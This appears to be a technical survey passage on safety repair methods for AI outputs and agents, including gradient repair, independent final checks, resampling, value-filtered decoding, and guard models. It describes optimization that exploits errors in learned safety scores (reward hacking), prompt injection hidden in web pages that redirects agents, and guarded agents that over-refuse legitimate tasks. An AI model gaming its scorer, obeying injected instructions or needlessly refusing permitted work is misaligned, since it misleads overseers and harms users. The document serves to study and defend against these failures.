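| Distance penalty | Closeness to the original candidate | A small change can still ruin a plan |
| Likelihood term | Closeness to what a generative model considers probable | Favours common outputs, including repetitive text |
| Projection | Closeness to the data manifold | Blends of realistic candidates may be impossible |
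| Early stopping | Whatever the remaining steps would have damaged | May stop before the candidate is safe |

Some direct evidence supports limiting distance in language models. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), perplexity rose steeply when strong methods steered three or more layers at full strength. It stayed flat when the researchers held the total push roughly constant, so the size of the total push did more damage than the number of layers. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) restores the hidden state's original length, caps its component along the steering direction and penalizes repeated words. Together, these limits cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third.

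A likelihood term adds −log p(x) to the energy, where p(x) is the probability a generative model assigns to the candidate x. This would help against the drifting vectors in Johansson's experiment if the model assigned a low probability to unfamiliar vectors. It is less reliable for text, because a language model can assign a very high probability to a repeated sentence.

All four remedies can undo a safety repair if the original candidate or the training data were unsafe. Suppose a driving model learned from people who pass cyclists at an average distance of 0.8 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the rule requires 1.5 metres. The proposed plan also leaves 0.8 metres, and the energy is (1.5 − x)² when the passing distance x is below the limit.

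- A distance penalty (x − 0.8)² with the same weight as the energy puts the car at 1.15 metres, halfway between the original and the limit.
- A likelihood term based on a bell curve fitted to these drivers also gives 1.15 metres if the energy has a weight of 12.5. Larger weights bring the car closer to 1.5 metres but never all the way.
- A denoiser trained on the same drivers, at a noise level of 0.2 metres, moves a repaired plan from 1.5 metres back to 1.15.
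- Early stopping after one repair step with η = 0.25 leaves the car at 1.15 metres too.

A convergence proof does not help here, because if no driver in the data left more than 1.4 metres, Zhang and colleagues' result for convex sets would guarantee that the final plan is close to the recorded range, and therefore below the limit.

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, measured a similar trade-off in language models. Adding a refusal direction to Qwen2.5-7B cut the share of harmful requests it answered from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut the share of harmless requests it answered fully from 56.3% to 38.4%. They then optimized the direction so that the model's hidden states would match those of the refusing model on harmful prompts and those of the original model on harmless ones. With the optimized direction, the model fully answered 61.3% of harmless requests but also answered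 27.5% of harmful ones, which preserved only about a quarter of the safety gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, the optimized direction preserved half of the gain.

A developer who can recognise unsafe training examples can remove them before fitting the likelihood model or the denoiser. LoMAP doesn't need retraining, because the developer can exclude unsafe plans from its search for neighbours. Blends of the remaining plans may still be unsafe, so the system should check the true constraint after the last step that makes the candidate more realistic. If nearly all the data are unsafe, as with the drivers, filtering leaves too few examples for a model to learn what a realistic safe plan looks like, and the developer has to collect new ones.

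## Checking the repair, and alternatives to gradients

A low learned energy at the end of a repair shows that the search worked, not that the output is safe. Before a system acts on the output, it needs a second judgement and a plan for what to do if that judgement is negative. A complete procedure could look like this:

1. Compute the candidate's learned energy. If it is low enough, go to step 3.
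2. Run the repair loop until the energy is below the threshold, including any margin. If the steps run out first, go to step 4.
3. Run a final check that the repair did not minimize. If the candidate passes, use it.
4. If attempts remain, start again from a new candidate. Otherwise, use the fallback.

A robot planner can compute exact distances along the whole path, tests can check a program, and a person or a classifier trained on different data can review a text. Such a check may be slow or give only a yes-or-no answer, but it has to run only once per attempt.

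Step 4 needs a new candidate because the old one already has a low energy, so the loop would leave it unchanged. The developer should keep the final check's score out of the energy, or the repair could exploit the check's errors too. The developer should also limit the number of attempts, because each one gives an unsafe candidate another chance to pass by mistake.

Wahi recommends deciding in advance what happens when independent evidence disagrees with the optimized score. In this procedure, the final check overrides the score. If there is no second attempt, this can lose correct repairs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed an AI agent that repairs software and resolved 32.5% of issues with one try. It resolved only 25.1% when another model had to approve the repair first, because that model rejected some correct repairs.

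### Why the energy cannot check itself

Suppose a repair loop brings 1,000 actions below the energy threshold. Of these, 900 are safe, and 100 are unsafe but score low because of an error in the energy function. All 1,000 would pass a second check with the same function, because the loop stopped only once each action was below the threshold.

Now suppose an independent check catches 90% of unsafe actions and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones. It passes 855 of the 900 safe actions and 10 of the 100 unsafe ones, so 1.2% of the actions the system uses are unsafe. If half of the unsafe actions always pass the check too, perhaps because both networks learned from the same data, the unsafe share rises to 6%.

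An independent score can also reveal over-optimization. When *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model to satisfy written grading criteria for medical answers, the independent score peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the optimized score kept climbing to 72%.

Using several checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

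### Sampling again instead of repairing

If a fraction p of a generator's outputs is safe and the check is reliable, finding a safe one takes 1/p draws on average. At p = 0.05, that is 20 draws, but 20 draws contain no safe output 36% of the time, and a 90% chance of finding one takes 45 draws. TAIL-Safe's gradient corrections needed 2.3 steps on average.

An average p can also hide cases where sampling almost never works. One language model in Iyengar's data solved 27% of mathematics problems per try. Ten tries solved 61% of them, not the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

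An imperfect check limits what sampling can achieve. Let a be the probability that a draw is both safe and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. If the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, Iyengar proves that the chance of ending up with a good one after N draws is

(a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose 5% of candidates are safe, and the check accepts 95% of safe candidates and 5% of unsafe ones. Then 4.75% of candidates are both safe and accepted, while 9.5% are accepted overall, so the chance that the system returns a safe candidate cannot exceed 50%, however many it draws. With the same check, if half the candidates were safe, the limit would be 95%.

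A candidate that passes only after many failures deserves extra suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had experts re-examine mathematical solutions that had passed an automatic check, and the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts needed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programming. Models solved the easy tasks early, and on the remaining hard ones a pass was more often false. When the paper penalized faulty code that passed its tests, further sampling soon did more harm than good.

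Avoiding gradients does not prevent a repair method from exploiting errors in a learned score. *SPAR* (2026) samples corrections to a robot's actions because following a learned score's gradient can in effect create adversarial examples. But *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, picking the highest-scoring of many samples also lowers true quality. Taking the first candidate that passes a threshold optimizes the score less strongly than searching for the best one.

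Sampling and correction can also work together. Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, start with an action from a robot's generative model and project it onto the safe set. Instead of executing the result, they mix it with noise and let the model denoise it again, repeating this until the model itself produces a safe action. The projected action's share of the mixture is

n = k/(k + δ)

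where δ is the distance the projection moved the action and k is a constant. With k = 1, a move of 0.25 gives a mixture of 80% action and 20% noise. A move of 1 gives equal parts, which leaves the model more freedom to choose another way round the obstacle.

With the combined method, a robot arm completed its task without a collision in 81% of attempts on a simulated shelf with obstacles absent from training, compared with 55% for projection alone and 32% for gradient guidance. On a real arm, the combined method achieved 55% and projection 40%. The method needs a safe set that a computer can project onto, so it suits known obstacles better than dangers that only a learned energy function can detect.

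### Filtering tokens by predicted safety

Value-filtered decoding, by Einbinder and colleagues, applies sampling to each token of a language model's response. A small network reads the model's hidden state and estimates the *value*, which is the probability that the finished response will be safe. For each position, the procedure is:

1. Draw a token from the language model. If the value with this token is at least a threshold c, keep it.
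2. Otherwise, draw up to 39 more tokens and keep the first that passes.
3. If none passes, use the one with the highest value.

The developer can limit how often the filter disturbs responses that would have been safe anyway. Suppose the values are exact, 90% of responses to every prompt are safe, and the threshold c is 0.3. Of the responses whose value ever drops below 0.3, at least 70% end unsafe. Only 10% of all responses are unsafe, so at most 14.3% of all responses drop that low, and at most 4.3% do so and still end safely. The filter therefore disturbs at most 4.8% of the safe responses.

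Learned values are not exact, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold c by conformal calibration. They record the lowest value each of many safe responses reaches, and choose c so that only a permitted share of these minimums falls below it. This guarantee applies to the unfiltered model's responses, so filtering does not invalidate it. However, it does not limit how many unsafe responses get through.

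Einbinder and colleagues also argue that a threshold tolerates errors better than the usual alternative, which multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV), where V is the value and λ sets the strength. If λ is 10 and the estimate of V is 0.2 too low, the token's weight falls by a factor of 7.4. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 treats a token the same whether its estimated value is 0.9 or 0.7. The advantage shrinks if many tokens have values close to the threshold.

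On one set of test prompts, 84% of the unfiltered responses were safe. The results with the filter depended on how many safe responses it was allowed to disturb:

| Permitted disturbance of safe responses | Safe | Helpful | Unchanged | Needed the highest-value fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% |
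| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% |

At the 5% limit, the filter preserved most responses but did not improve safety. Part of the drop in helpfulness was intended, since the judge also counted compliance with harmful requests as helpful.

To test robustness, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the values. Even with noise twice as large as the values' normal variation, 87.5% to 94.5% of responses were safe across three datasets, compared with 92.5% to 93.5% without noise. The filter beat the reweighting method in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, the filter was allowed to disturb 45% to 85% of safe responses in this test, while the reweighting method ran at the weakest of its usual settings. Fresh noise at every token also tends to average out over a response, unlike errors the network makes consistently.

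The same language model labeled the training data for safety and judged the test responses, so the network could have learned that model's mistakes without the test revealing them. Its judgments matched people's on 256 of 280 examples. In one printed example, the unfiltered model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb, while the filtered one began to describe the bomb's parts. Checking the finished response could catch such cases.

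### Plans made of text and tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or buying things online. Its plans seldom have a useful gradient because they are text, which cannot change gradually. Changing one word can turn a command that deletes a temporary folder into one that deletes everything. The consequences also depend on websites, operating systems and people, and a computer cannot backpropagate through these. Many developers also cannot access the model's hidden states, because they use a commercial model over the internet.

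*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) trains a recovery policy for such agents. The system, ReGuard, is a 1-billion-parameter language model that learns by trial and error in a simulator. It estimates how close each possible action will eventually bring the agent to failure, assuming the agent then acts as safely as it can. If ReGuard predicts that the agent's proposed action will still lead to failure, it substitutes a safer one.

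In one test, language models steered a simulated car around obstacles using only a text description of the scene. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of drives, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, and 85.2% for a controller given the exact positions. However, ReGuard overestimated its own abilities, identifying only 56% of the actions from which it then failed to recover.

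Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. They paired it with a recovery policy that had succeeded in 81.9% of drives on its own, but the combination barely improved on the unprotected agents. The monitor often raised the alarm too late for the policy to recover. A detector that triggers a fallback therefore needs to account for how much time the fallback requires.

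In a shopping test, the agent had to get a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. In a third test, ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated driver. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, although the researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre and ReGuard only had to phrase the advice persuasively. ReGuard must be retrained for each new safety rule, and training requires a simulator that reports failures reliably.

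*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIAD, which has the agent correct itself. Before each tool call, a guard model with 9 billion parameters reads the task, the history and the proposed action. It outputs a decision to proceed, revise the plan or refuse, along with a written explanation. The guard checks every revised plan. If it has not approved the plan after three revisions, the task ends without the action.

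Revision is useful when a legitimate task contains a malicious instruction, such as a command hidden in a web page that the agent reads. Sun and colleagues tested this on four agents, using 51 tasks and 40 attacks. On average, TRIAD cut the attacks' success rate from 74.5% to 10.4% and raised completion of the legitimate tasks from 28.5% to 68.6%. Without the guard's special training, only 5.5% of attacks succeeded, but the agents refused so often that they completed 26.4% of the tasks.

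The guard that wrote the feedback also gave the final approval, so a plan could pass the guard without being safe. The test was more independent because it measured whether the attacker achieved their goal. In 93.4% of cases where the guard sent a plan back for revision, one more round was enough, which left little opportunity to exploit the guard's errors.

### When predicted consequences help

Some guardrails ask a language model to predict what an action will lead to before the agent carries it out. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents without predictions, agents that could request them, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on them. In office-style digital tasks, each agent received scores out of 100 for respecting safety limits and for completing the task:

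| Agent | No prediction (safety / task) | Optional prediction (safety / task) | Compulsory check (safety / task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The compulsory check made all four agents safer here, while optional predictions had mixed effects. In simulated household tasks, the check raised Gemini's rate of confirmed safe success from 20.4% to 33.0%, but lowered GLM's from 28.3% to 21.2% and hardly changed the other two agents' rates. The check also used 6.3 times as many tokens in the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

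The predictions were part of the problem. Models could be accurate overall and still miss many of the risky actions, and several detected far fewer risks beyond the next action. The agents also used the predictions poorly. In the digital tasks, they changed their action after about 90% of consultations, but at most 20% of the recorded safety corrections succeeded.

To test whether the predictions' content mattered, Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations with irrelevant text but kept the verdicts. Qwen's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its task score fell by 10.5. Blocking alone was therefore enough for safety, while the explanations helped the agent find another way to do the task. When the researchers also reversed the verdicts, safety reached 90.1 but task completion fell to 13.7, probably because the agent could do very little.

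They also replaced the predictions with the actual results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. Qwen scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as with ordinary predictions. Checking one action correctly does not prevent a later violation, so an agent also needs a check on the whole sequence of actions.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method that fits | What it requires |
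|---|---|---|
| Continuous actions, little time, few safe samples | Gradient repair | A learned energy with a usable slope and an independent final check |
| A safety rule that an engineer can write down | Projection or a barrier function | An accurate model of movement if the system moves |
| A generator that often produces safe outputs | Sampling again | A check with few false passes |
| Chat responses from a model the developer controls | Value-filtered decoding | Access to hidden states and labelled responses |
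| An agent for which stopping is dangerous | A learned recovery policy | A realistic simulator |
| A legitimate task mixed with malicious instructions | Written feedback and revision | A guard that can separate the two |

Developers can also combine these methods. If half of a robot's proposed actions are safe and the samples are independent, five samples contain at least one safe action 97% of the time. The system then needs gradient repair only in the remaining 3% of cases.
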